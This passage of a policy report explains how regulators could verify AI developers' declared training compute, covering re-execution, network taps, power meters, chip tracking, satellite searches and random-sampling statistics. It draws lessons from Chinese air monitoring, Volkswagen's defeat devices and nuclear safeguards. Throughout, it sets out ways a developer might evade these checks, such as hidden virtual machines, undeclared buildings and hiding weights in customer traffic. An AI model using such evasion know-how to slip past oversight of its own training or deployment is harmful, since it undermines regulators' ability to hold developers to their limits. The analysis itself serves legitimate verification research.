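Re-execution could settle much of the dispute over the 10,000 chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the regulator confirmed that the model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 8.7 trillion tokens, it could calculate the 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations without relying on the developer's estimate of how busy the chips were. Checking the start and end of the run would also rule out earlier training of that model.

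The regulator could also re-run some of the computing labelled "serving". If the training run had crossed the legal threshold, three random entries would almost certainly include a false one, as in an audit, and re-running them would help the regulator recognise it. If the developer had committed to its answers every night and had to use fresh random numbers from the regulator, it couldn't fill the log with old answers. Generating new ones would use up the computing it wanted for training.

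Models often learn from text they have written themselves, particularly in reinforcement learning. A developer could generate this text, label the work as serving customers, and pass every check that reruns the computation. The regulator would still need an auditor to confirm that customers had asked for the answers.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer could eventually offer similar evidence without showing anyone its weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if the developer had trained on twice as much data as it committed to, seven random checks would find undeclared data with 99% probability. But these checks cover only steps that the developer recorded. To catch unrecorded steps, their design uses the device on the network cables to count messages between servers.

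If all 10,000 chips attested that they were running approved software, the regulator would have evidence about every machine on the list. The declared run is 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations below the threshold. A hidden virtual machine using 1% of the site's capacity would need almost four years to perform that many operations, but one using half the capacity could do it within the month, and the reports on the approved software might look the same.

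A developer with another 5,000 chips in an unlisted building could pass every check on its declared jobs, because the regulator wouldn't know those chips existed.

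## What changes when the verifier installs its own instruments?

Re-execution and cryptographic proofs rely on the developer's files, and attestation relies on chips in the developer's building. A regulator that wants to depend less on either can install its own equipment, such as a device on the network cables or a meter on the power supply. The regulator would then take the measurements itself, at least at the sites it knows about.

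A factory that runs its own sulphur meter chooses the model and its position in the chimney, calibrates it and reports the readings. An instrument is verifier-installed if the verifier chooses, supplies or places it. In practice the two sides often share these tasks. An inspector may supply a meter that the factory then maintains, or the factory may own a meter that sends its readings straight to the inspector. China's air-monitoring stations provide unusually good evidence about which tasks a verifier most needs to take over.

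### Air pollution in 123 Chinese cities

Before automation, local environmental bureaus in China collected the readings from their cities' monitoring stations and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. The central government judged local leaders partly on air quality. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. Around 2013 the central government connected the stations to a national system that received their readings in real time and published them every hour. The system raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

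Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this change to measure how much the cities had been underreporting. They compared readings from just before and just after each city's switch, using 654 stations in 123 cities and looking mainly at PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. Actual pollution would not be expected to jump on the day a city changes its reporting system, so a jump in the readings would suggest that the earlier ones were too low. Reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation, and the increase lasted.

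Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did readings from American consulates in five cities. Cities could choose to switch before the government's deadline, and some might have picked a season when falling pollution would mask the change. Greenstone and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 84 cities that switched at the deadline and found an even larger jump of 57 micrograms. The new system also required more hours of data for each daily figure, but they found this alone could not explain the result.

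Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no statistically significant change. PM10 determined a city's score on the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from lowering the nitrogen dioxide or sulphur dioxide figures.

Underreporting varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates, 33 showed a statistically significant increase in reported pollution after monitoring was automated. The average increase was 28.2 micrograms, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more.

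The stations kept the same PM10 equipment and measurement method throughout. The government bought new instruments for other pollutants, but for PM10 it mainly changed how readings were handled after the sensor produced them. A verifier may therefore gain a lot by receiving data directly from an instrument the prover already owns.

### The firms that took over the stations

After automation the cities still maintained the stations, and some officials interfered with the air that reached the sensors. Some sprayed water nearby, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the air intakes. In 2016 the central government handed nearly 1,500 stations to six outside firms. It chose the firms by tender, assigned them to cities and paid them itself.

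The six firms also sold monitoring equipment and services to local governments, so a city could reward the firm that ran its stations by giving it other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examined pairs of cities and firms that did business at least once between 2015 and 2018. In 2015, such a pair had a 12.5% chance of having a contract in a given quarter. After the reform, this chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm running a city's stations than for the other five.

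After a city signed a contract with its operator, the stations reported 3.3–5% less pollution, while satellite estimates showed no significant change. Local regulators also penalised factories near the stations less often for air pollution, relative to factories 30–45 kilometres away. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary, the most powerful local official, was still young enough for promotion.

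This evidence is weaker than the evidence on automation, because cities chose whether and when to sign contracts. The satellite estimates also match the ground readings only loosely, so they could miss a small improvement in the air. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why the readings would fall just after these contracts and why ambitious officials would sign more of them. Fisman and colleagues found no sign that reported pollution was already falling before the contracts.

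China had adopted two of the changes tested in Gujarat, where someone other than the polluter chose the auditor and paid it. But it let the station operators earn other income from the cities they monitored, the same conflict of interest Arthur Andersen had at Enron. The damage was limited, since a 3.3–5% reduction is far smaller than the underreporting that automation had exposed. A regulator that hires a company to maintain its instruments in AI data centres should still forbid that company to sell other services to the developer.

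### Volkswagen's diesels on the road

A verifier with its own accurate instrument can still reach the wrong conclusion if the prover knows when the instrument is measuring, as American regulators learned from Volkswagen's diesel cars.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested the emissions of three cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

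The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxides, and the second 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The California Air Resources Board, a state regulator, then ran the two worst cars through the standard test cycle on rollers in its own laboratory. Both passed. The first emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and the second 0.016, against a limit of about 0.043. The regulator's equipment measured the exhaust correctly, but the results did not show how the cars behaved on the road.

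Ordinary faults were unlikely to explain the difference, because Thompson and colleagues had scanned the cars for fault codes and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should normally emit less than cold ones. But they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars, and they did not establish what caused the difference.

Their report's summary did not name the manufacturers. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that both high emitters were Volkswagens.

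On 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the report, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that circumvented EPA emissions standards. The software was in 2.0-litre diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It used inputs such as air pressure and engine running time, which closely matched the conditions of the official test, according to Scientific American.

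Neither the manufacturers' tests of cars already in use nor the EPA's own laboratory checks had revealed the problem. The road tests that did were cheap, with a project award of about $69,387, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for this kind of software.

The regulator wrongly assumed that a car would run the same way during a test as at other times. An AI regulator makes a similar assumption if it measures a data centre only during announced visits. An instrument that runs all month leaves the developer no unmeasured hours in which to behave differently. But it also exposes much more of the developer's business to the regulator's equipment, so the developer has more reason to worry about what that equipment does.

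### When each side distrusts the device

Nuclear inspectors have dealt for decades with the worry that an instrument will reveal more than the inspector needs to know. If two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads, an inspector may want to confirm that a closed container holds one. A radiation detector could identify the plutonium inside, but a detailed reading might also reveal how the host state designs its weapons.

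The inspector needs to know that the detector is genuine and unaltered. The host needs to know that it is safe to use near a weapon and won't leak secrets. Nuclear specialists call the first requirement authentication and the second certification. The two conflict because each side wants to examine the detector in private, and each will suspect what the other did while it had the detector. If the inspector brings the detector, the host may fear a hidden transmitter. If the host takes it away for a week to check, the inspector may get back a detector that always gives the result the host wants.

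An information barrier keeps the detailed reading inside a sealed box, where a small computer compares it with agreed criteria and turns on a green or red light. The inspector sees only the light, so the host has less to fear from the inspector. But the inspector now has to trust the computer, because they can't check the light against the raw reading. A barrier that makes it easier for the host to certify the equipment can therefore make it harder for the inspector to authenticate it.

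One solution would be electronics that both sides can fully inspect. Cankaya is pessimistic about this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noting that researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a chip by changing the tiny amounts of impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuits. The change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

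### Seals, cameras and a random draw

Inspectors therefore also control who can reach a device. They might seal its box by passing a loop of wire or optical fibre through the latch and recording the loop's unique pattern. An inspector who later finds the seal broken or replaced knows that someone may have opened the box, although the seal doesn't keep anyone out. The inspector has to assume that nobody can copy the seal perfectly and that the box has no other opening.

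Cameras record what happens between inspectors' visits. A camera can sign each picture so that nobody can replace it later, although the signature doesn't help if someone has blocked the view or turned off the lights. If the pictures stop for a day, the inspector may not be able to tell an ordinary power failure from an attempt to hide something, and may have to measure everything in the room again.

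Joint custody means that neither side can reach the device alone. After examining it together, the two sides can store it in a room with two locks and hold one key each, or each can put its own seal on the door. Joint custody has to begin as soon as the examination ends, because either side could alter the device in even an hour alone with it.

The inspector can also choose at random among identical devices. Suppose the host supplies ten detectors. The inspector picks one for the measurement and five others to take home and dismantle. If the host has altered one of the ten, the inspector has a 10% chance of using it and a 50% chance of dismantling it. Altering more detectors doesn't improve the host's odds. With two altered, the chance that the inspector uses one of them and dismantles neither is about 9%. The host keeps the detector used for the measurement, since it may contain secrets.

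If the inspector supplies the detectors instead, the host can use the same method to look for hidden transmitters. In either case, random choice helps only if taking a device apart would reveal the alteration. Random choice also doesn't protect against a design flaw, because all ten detectors would have it. Using detectors from different manufacturers would reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but the two sides would then have several designs to examine.

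Cankaya considers seals and cameras useful extra protection for AI data centres, but doubts that anyone will soon make equipment that reliably reveals all tampering by a capable state. The proposed system therefore depends on physical monitoring for the foreseeable future.

### Eight tonnes of plutonium and a 1% error

Even a genuine instrument that nobody has altered makes errors. To check a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors calculate a material balance:

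missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

If the measurements were perfect and no plutonium had gone missing, the result would be zero. But in a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, much of the plutonium is dissolved in liquid inside tanks and pipes. Inspectors have to estimate its weight from the volume and concentration of the liquid, and neither measurement is exact.

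Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1% in that amount is about 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon, so the error would be enough for about ten.

Suppose the yearly balance has a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, the errors follow a bell curve, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They would raise an alarm only if at least 132 kilograms seemed to be missing. If 8 kilograms were missing, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to just 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, about 263 kilograms would have to be missing, enough for 33 weapons.

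Taking more readings reduces only the errors that are independent of each other. Suppose the plant processes the 8 tonnes in 400 batches of 20 kilograms, and each measurement is off by about 1%, or 0.2 kilograms. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the total is only 0.2 × √400 = 4 kilograms. The total is off by 80 kilograms if the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, because they add up. A second instrument with its own calibration would then help much more than another thousand readings from the first.

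Inspectors could also calculate a balance every month. If the error shrank in proportion to the amount of plutonium, it would be about 6.7 kilograms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would set off that month's alarm about a third of the time, and a plant with no losses would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Because of these limits, inspectors also rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone could have removed the material.

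A 5% error in the measured total for the site's 10,000 chips would make no difference when checking the declared training run, which is far below the European threshold. But a full month of training would exceed the threshold only narrowly, and the same error could hide that. One instrument could therefore be accurate enough to test the developer's declaration but not to prove a violation.

### A tap on the data centre's cables

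In 2026 Cankaya proposed a way for rival states to check each other's AI data centres without sharing any trusted chips. The main instrument is a network tap, a device already in common use. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps for legal surveillance. Those users generally trust their own equipment, but under an agreement between rival states, the data centre's owner would have to let a rival's device handle its secrets.

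The proposed system records traffic in five steps:

1. An optical splitter copies the light in a network cable and sends the copy to the tap.
2. The tap hashes the data in small groups. Its circuits are simple, can't be reprogrammed and don't interpret the content.
3. The hashes leave through the prover's equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back again. This removes any message hidden in the light itself, and sending the hashes in batches or at random times removes any message hidden in their timing.
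4. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that nothing else has left.
5. The prover keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and lists what each part contains.

The simplest splitters are glass fibres fused together. They contain no electronics, so both sides can check one under a microscope. A splitter after the third step sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the verifier's device, which can confirm that the prover forwarded the hashes unchanged.

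Only the hashes leave the data centre. They commit the prover to the traffic without revealing it, much like the nightly root of a job log. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random, and the prover must produce the matching data in a secure room on its own premises. Computers trusted by each side re-run the work there. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the prover fails the check.

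The design handles the nuclear inspectors' two problems separately. The verifier supplies the tap, so it doesn't have to authenticate a device its rival built. The prover can't be sure what is inside the tap, but it can check every hash that comes out, so it doesn't need to certify the tap's circuits as long as it controls everything the tap can send.

A malicious device could still leak a little information by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The error would reveal one bit, enough to answer a single yes-or-no question. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how many errors they will tolerate before they investigate.

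### What the tap still takes on trust

The system replaces trust in shared chips with several other assumptions:

- Guards, cameras and other sensors reliably monitor the building, everyone who enters it and the equipment they touch.
- The monitored servers have no untapped link to the outside, and inspectors can confirm this by checking the cables.
- Whoever installed the taps did so correctly. The design doesn't yet explain how to secure the installation.
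- Each side can build or buy at least a simple device that its rival hasn't compromised.
- The prover can store or exactly reproduce the traffic, and can explain nearly everything that leaves the servers. Cankaya asks engineers how feasible this second requirement is.
- A state that wants to cheat also wants to avoid being caught, so a reasonable chance of detection will deter it.
- The verifier knows about every relevant data centre.

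Untapped cables are particularly important because even an accurate tap records only the cable it is attached to. The verifier therefore needs people to inspect the building for untapped cables, as well as instruments to measure the traffic.

The two sides also need to agree on what to do when a check fails. A mismatch might mean the prover lied about a job, but a random memory error or a fault in the checking software could also cause one. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system to learn which false alarms are common, and to agree on an investigation procedure that ends by identifying either a technical fault or deliberate cheating. The design doesn't specify this procedure, partly because it is a political question.

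Monitoring chips that answer customers' requests looks easier than monitoring chips that train models. A few hundred chips can often answer requests without exchanging much data with the rest of the site, so the verifier could tap the links around each such group. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the verifier would have to put its taps around the whole training cluster or use taps that can handle the very fast links inside it. Engineers are still studying whether optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

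Cankaya calls the proposal a working draft and publishes it partly so that experts can point out mistakes. Some components need more work. Researchers have mostly worked out how to hash traffic at full speed with simple circuits, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does it. The arrangement in which distrustful devices check each other still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it.

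### Power meters

A power meter outside the chips is simpler to install than a set of network taps, and its readings don't pass through the developer's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone constrain hidden computing only weakly. In the worst case, they can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, though further restrictions can reduce this figure to 0.059. Even the lower figure assumes that the developer can't forge the meter's readings, so the verifier would still need to protect the meter.

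### Taps on the 10,000 chips

Taps would give the regulator new evidence about the serving half of the declaration. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the 26 trillion tokens of declared serving come to about 100 terabytes over the month, or 40 megabytes a second. That is modest for a data centre of this size, though the taps would also have to hash everything else on the same cables. Cankaya's cost estimate for such taps assumes that the total traffic on the cables is no more than about 100 times the expected customer traffic.

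If the taps recorded far less text than the declaration implied, the regulator would have a reason to investigate. The gap alone wouldn't prove that the developer had lied, because some models write long passages of reasoning that use computing but are never sent to the customer, so they wouldn't appear in the traffic. The regulator could re-run a sample of the requests, including the hidden reasoning, to see how much computing they needed.

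Confirming a tenth of the serving would rule out a crossing on this month's computing at this site, and that tenth comes to about 10 terabytes of text. The tap's hashes would be better evidence of that serving than the developer's job log, because they would come from the regulator's device and commit the developer to data that had crossed the cable.

An auditor would still have to check with customers that the sales were genuine, but could now ask them to confirm specific requests that the taps recorded.

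## How could undeclared activity be found?

A regulator could learn a lot about the 10,000 chips in the running example by tapping the cables, re-running jobs and talking to customers, but those methods would not show whether the developer had another 5,000 chips in a building it never mentioned.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared nuclear fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

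Nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Iraq nearly developed a weapon despite being inspected. In each case, though, other people discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. Besides its nuclear material, a state that signs has to report on its uranium mines, nuclear research, manufacture of key equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for dust that might contain enriched uranium. They could also request access to a suspect site under the older agreements, but Baker notes that this was much harder politically.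 National intelligence agencies often provide the first tip about undeclared activity.

For a state with the Protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use if it has found no sign that declared material was diverted and no sign of undeclared material or activities. For a state without the Protocol, it vouches only for the declared material. The broader conclusion is a judgement based on a search that found nothing, so its value depends on how likely the search was to detect a violation. Baker reports no known major failures of the strengthened system. But the system has faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and others may have gone undetected.

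AI inspectors could ask for similar access, but they would have no equivalent of the dust samples, because a chip looks the same whether or not it has been used to train a forbidden model.

Undeclared computing could take place in known data centres, where some of the computing may be unexplained, or in data centres that nobody declared. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could split the work between the two. In the running example, the declared training run is 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations below the European threshold. The developer could perform half of the extra operations needed to reach it at the known site and half at an undeclared one. A regulator that looked only for gaps of 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations would miss both halves, so it should investigate gaps of 2.4 × 10²⁴.

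### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares all declared computing with what the hardware could have done, to see whether any capacity is unexplained. The 10,000 chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in thirty days at full speed. The developer says they averaged 40% of this. If the regulator knows only that they ran at between 30% and 50%, the month's total could be anywhere from 7.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That range is 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations wide, as large as the declared training run.

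This uncertainty makes the customer evidence much less useful. If the regulator knew that the chips had done 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in total, it could rule out a 10²⁵-operation training run on this month's computing by confirming a tenth of the declared serving, or $2.6 million of genuine sales. But if utilisation might have been 50%, the chips could have done that much training and still had 3 × 10²⁴ operations left for customers. The regulator would then have to confirm about 57% of the declared serving, or $15 million of sales.

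Re-running parts of the training would help establish the size of the declared run, but it would not show what else the chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to check this by accounting for the chips' time. The data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, and the verifier checks the entries. The data centre must then show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

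The site has 7.2 million chip-hours available in the month. At 40% utilisation, the declared training run takes 3.6 million of them. Suppose the regulator times a sample of the same work on identical chips and finds that it runs at 50% utilisation. The whole run should then have taken only 2.88 million chip-hours, which leaves 720,000 unexplained. At the higher utilisation, those hours are enough for another 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

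Baker and colleagues would look for jobs that ran slower than necessary, chips that draw more power than the declared work needs, and detailed physical measurements that don't match that work. But honest training runs also lose time when chips fail or wait for data, and a small sample may miss those delays. Predicting how fast a given job should run on a given cluster is still an open problem. If the regulator could narrow the range to 38–42%, it would need to confirm only 17% of the serving.

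The regulator also has to know how many chips there are and what they can do. Many AI chips work about twice as fast when they use shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer that secretly switched formats could double the peak speed on which the calculation depends. Sensors could help, since power readings at least let the regulator put an upper limit on total computation, but Baker and colleagues think keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor on every chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

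A verifier could also make the unexplained hours less useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the developer's code. If the 5,000 serving chips in the example were split into about 39 such groups, the developer would find it hard to use them for one large training run, whatever it wrote in the log. The chips could still generate text for a model to learn from, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the restriction. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably build this system with minor changes to existing technology.

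Inspectors also need to check known buildings for unlisted chips. The IAEA compares nuclear facilities with their plans, including during construction, to find hidden rooms and pipes. Inspectors could do the same at data centres.

### Following chips from the factory

The chips in a developer's undeclared building probably came from one of very few factories, even though the building itself could be anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A register that tracked chips from the factory onward could show, for example, that a developer that declared 10,000 chips had received 15,000.

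Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, each of which might look too small to matter.

Under a custody scheme, inspectors would check random samples of registered chips from manufacture until destruction. If a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 5,000 of them, inspectors who ask to see 600 at random have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. Every chip needs an identity that is hard to copy, or the country could show them a substitute. Inspectors also have to trust the factory's count and confirm that chips reported as scrapped were destroyed.

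Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't make the signal travel faster. However, anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can answer from another computer while the chip runs elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method probably needs more secure chips, whereas inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

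The chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI's public map of large data centres covered only about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the rest is missing because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, not because it is secret.

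Customs and financial records could help reveal some undeclared activity. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need. The United States already checks some buyers of military equipment before and after shipment. These checks depend on accurate paperwork, and a buyer can use shell companies or older chips to avoid attention.

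### Looking for the building

Large data centres need cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are about as fast as the chips in the running example, draws roughly 10 megawatts. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are rare on buildings that small. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of smaller sites with the time each would need to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation.

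| Hidden chips | Power | What a satellite might see | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | About 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | About 8 years |

A program that searches satellite images for data centres found all the test sites above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This result is the main evidence for the 10-megawatt limit, but Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

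A second building with 5,000 chips would draw about 5 megawatts, so it might escape notice. In 28 days it could supply the 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations that the declared run lacks. To hide a larger site, an owner could put it underground or pump its heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

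Electricity records could provide a second clue, because data centres use a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. However, some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand. The regulator would also have to trust the utility's records, which might not cover a data centre with its own power station. Satellites are the most readily available of these methods because they can observe a country without its permission, but someone still has to visit a suspicious building to learn what is inside.

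Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a site must be to escape detection, but not how long it could stay hidden, which matters as much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. If the country that is behind secretly continues, the leader has to detect this and respond before its rival catches up. A delay that is acceptable in the first year may be too long in the third, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and shortens the time needed to catch up. The regulator would have about 58 days to find a hidden site with 5,000 chips and act before the site completed a run of 10²⁵ operations from scratch.

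### People who know

The people who work on a training run would know about it even if it were hidden from satellites. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as construction and maintenance workers.

If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because an organisation can choose loyal staff and the same threat can silence all of them. AI systems that take over engineering work would reduce the number of people who need to know about the project.

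Staff can report a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees read some of the claims in confidence. They also want the verifier to meet staff regularly in person, so that an employer can't stop reports by blocking messages. Rewards may help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues recount that three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. The company had settled the case for $415 million in 2016.

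Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody intends to report one, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other about details. The verifier has to question the right people and recognise rehearsed answers. Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes much sooner than new chips or sensors, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that vets and watches its staff.

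National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without the other side's cooperation. They already have the staff and equipment, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But an agency may be unwilling to show its evidence, so other countries have to trust both its competence and its motives. Its conclusions can also be wrong. The best-known example is Iraq, where earlier inspections had missed a real weapons programme. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded partly because their intelligence indicated that Iraq still had banned weapons programmes, but investigators afterwards found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

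### Does everything depend on counting the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, they monitor only the computing that developers choose to show them. On this view, signed logs, proofs and network taps achieve little until someone has a reliable count of the world's AI chips. The present count is far from good enough. A million chips may be unaccounted for, and a hundred thousand of them, assembled in one place, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days.

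The rule determines how accurate the chip count must be. If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, 5,000 hidden chips would take about 16 years to reach it, so inspectors would not need to find them. This margin will shrink as chips improve and developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep AI below a given level of capability indefinitely, and see verification partly as a way to gain time to build defences.

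Governments could also track every new chip. They would then have to search for existing hidden stocks only once, and those chips would gradually wear out or become outdated. New chips could require a regularly renewed licence to keep working at full speed, so a stolen chip would soon be of little use. This would require chips that are very hard to tamper with, which manufacturers can't yet make reliably. Neither measure would stop someone from using chips they had already hidden.

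The objection is strongest for a treaty that forbids anyone to train a model above some size, because training such a model at a secret site would break it. A regulator has an easier task if it only wants to know how much computing went into a model already on sale. Re-execution checks of the whole training run could expose training of that model in a second building, but not a different model that the developer trained there and kept for itself.

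## How does confidence build up, and when is it enough to act on?

A regulator can't repeat a whole training run, question every employee or inspect every building. It has to draw conclusions from what it can examine, then decide whether it is sure enough to clear or accuse the developer.

### What random checks can show

Suppose that a share p of the entries in the developer's log are false and that the regulator checks entries at random. A single check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true entry. If the regulator draws n entries independently, the probability that they are all true is (1 − p)ⁿ. The detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one false entry, is therefore

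1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Checks | Chance of catching a false rate of 1% | Chance of catching a false rate of 0.1% | False rate that a clean result rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% or more |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% or more |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 0.3% or more |
| 3,000 | over 99.99% | 95% | 0.1% or more |

The formula does not include the size of the log, which matters only when the sample is a large part of it. If 1% of the entries are false, each random draw has a 1% chance of hitting one, however long the log is. With 300 checks, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 95.1% for the month's 7.2 million entries and 95.4% for a log of 7,200. In a log of 500 entries with five false ones, 300 checks would find at least one 99% of the time.

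A clean sample never proves that there are no false entries. Plant-health inspectors face the same limit when checking a shipment for pests. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) advises them that a sample can only show, with some level of confidence, that infestation is below a certain rate. Inspectors commonly use 99% confidence for plants intended for planting and 80–95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers, presumably because a pest on a living plant has longer to spread.

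The formula also assumes that the regulator recognises every false entry it draws. If it recognises only half of them, its chance of catching at least one in 300 checks, when 1% of entries are false, falls from 95% to 78%. The draws must also be independent. If the regulator saved effort by checking 300 entries from one randomly chosen day, a developer that had put all its false entries into three of the month's thirty days would escape detection 90% of the time.

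Random checks are unlikely to catch a single violation that does all the damage. If one entry in 7.2 million is false, 300 checks have a 1 in 24,000 chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require checking 95% of the log. This is why a rule against sending a model's weights out of the building is hard to enforce by sampling. The weights in the running example take up 200 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the roughly 100 terabytes of text that customers would receive in a month. If the developer hid the weights in that traffic, 300 random checks would have only a 45% chance of finding any part of them.

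When only a small part of a record is false, a quick test of the whole record may be better than a thorough test of a sample. Baker and colleagues recommend this against a developer that joins records of two different training runs, since only the point where they join is false and a sudden jump in the weights there could reveal it.

The declared month is at the other extreme, because a crossing would require so much false serving that three random entries are enough.

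### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

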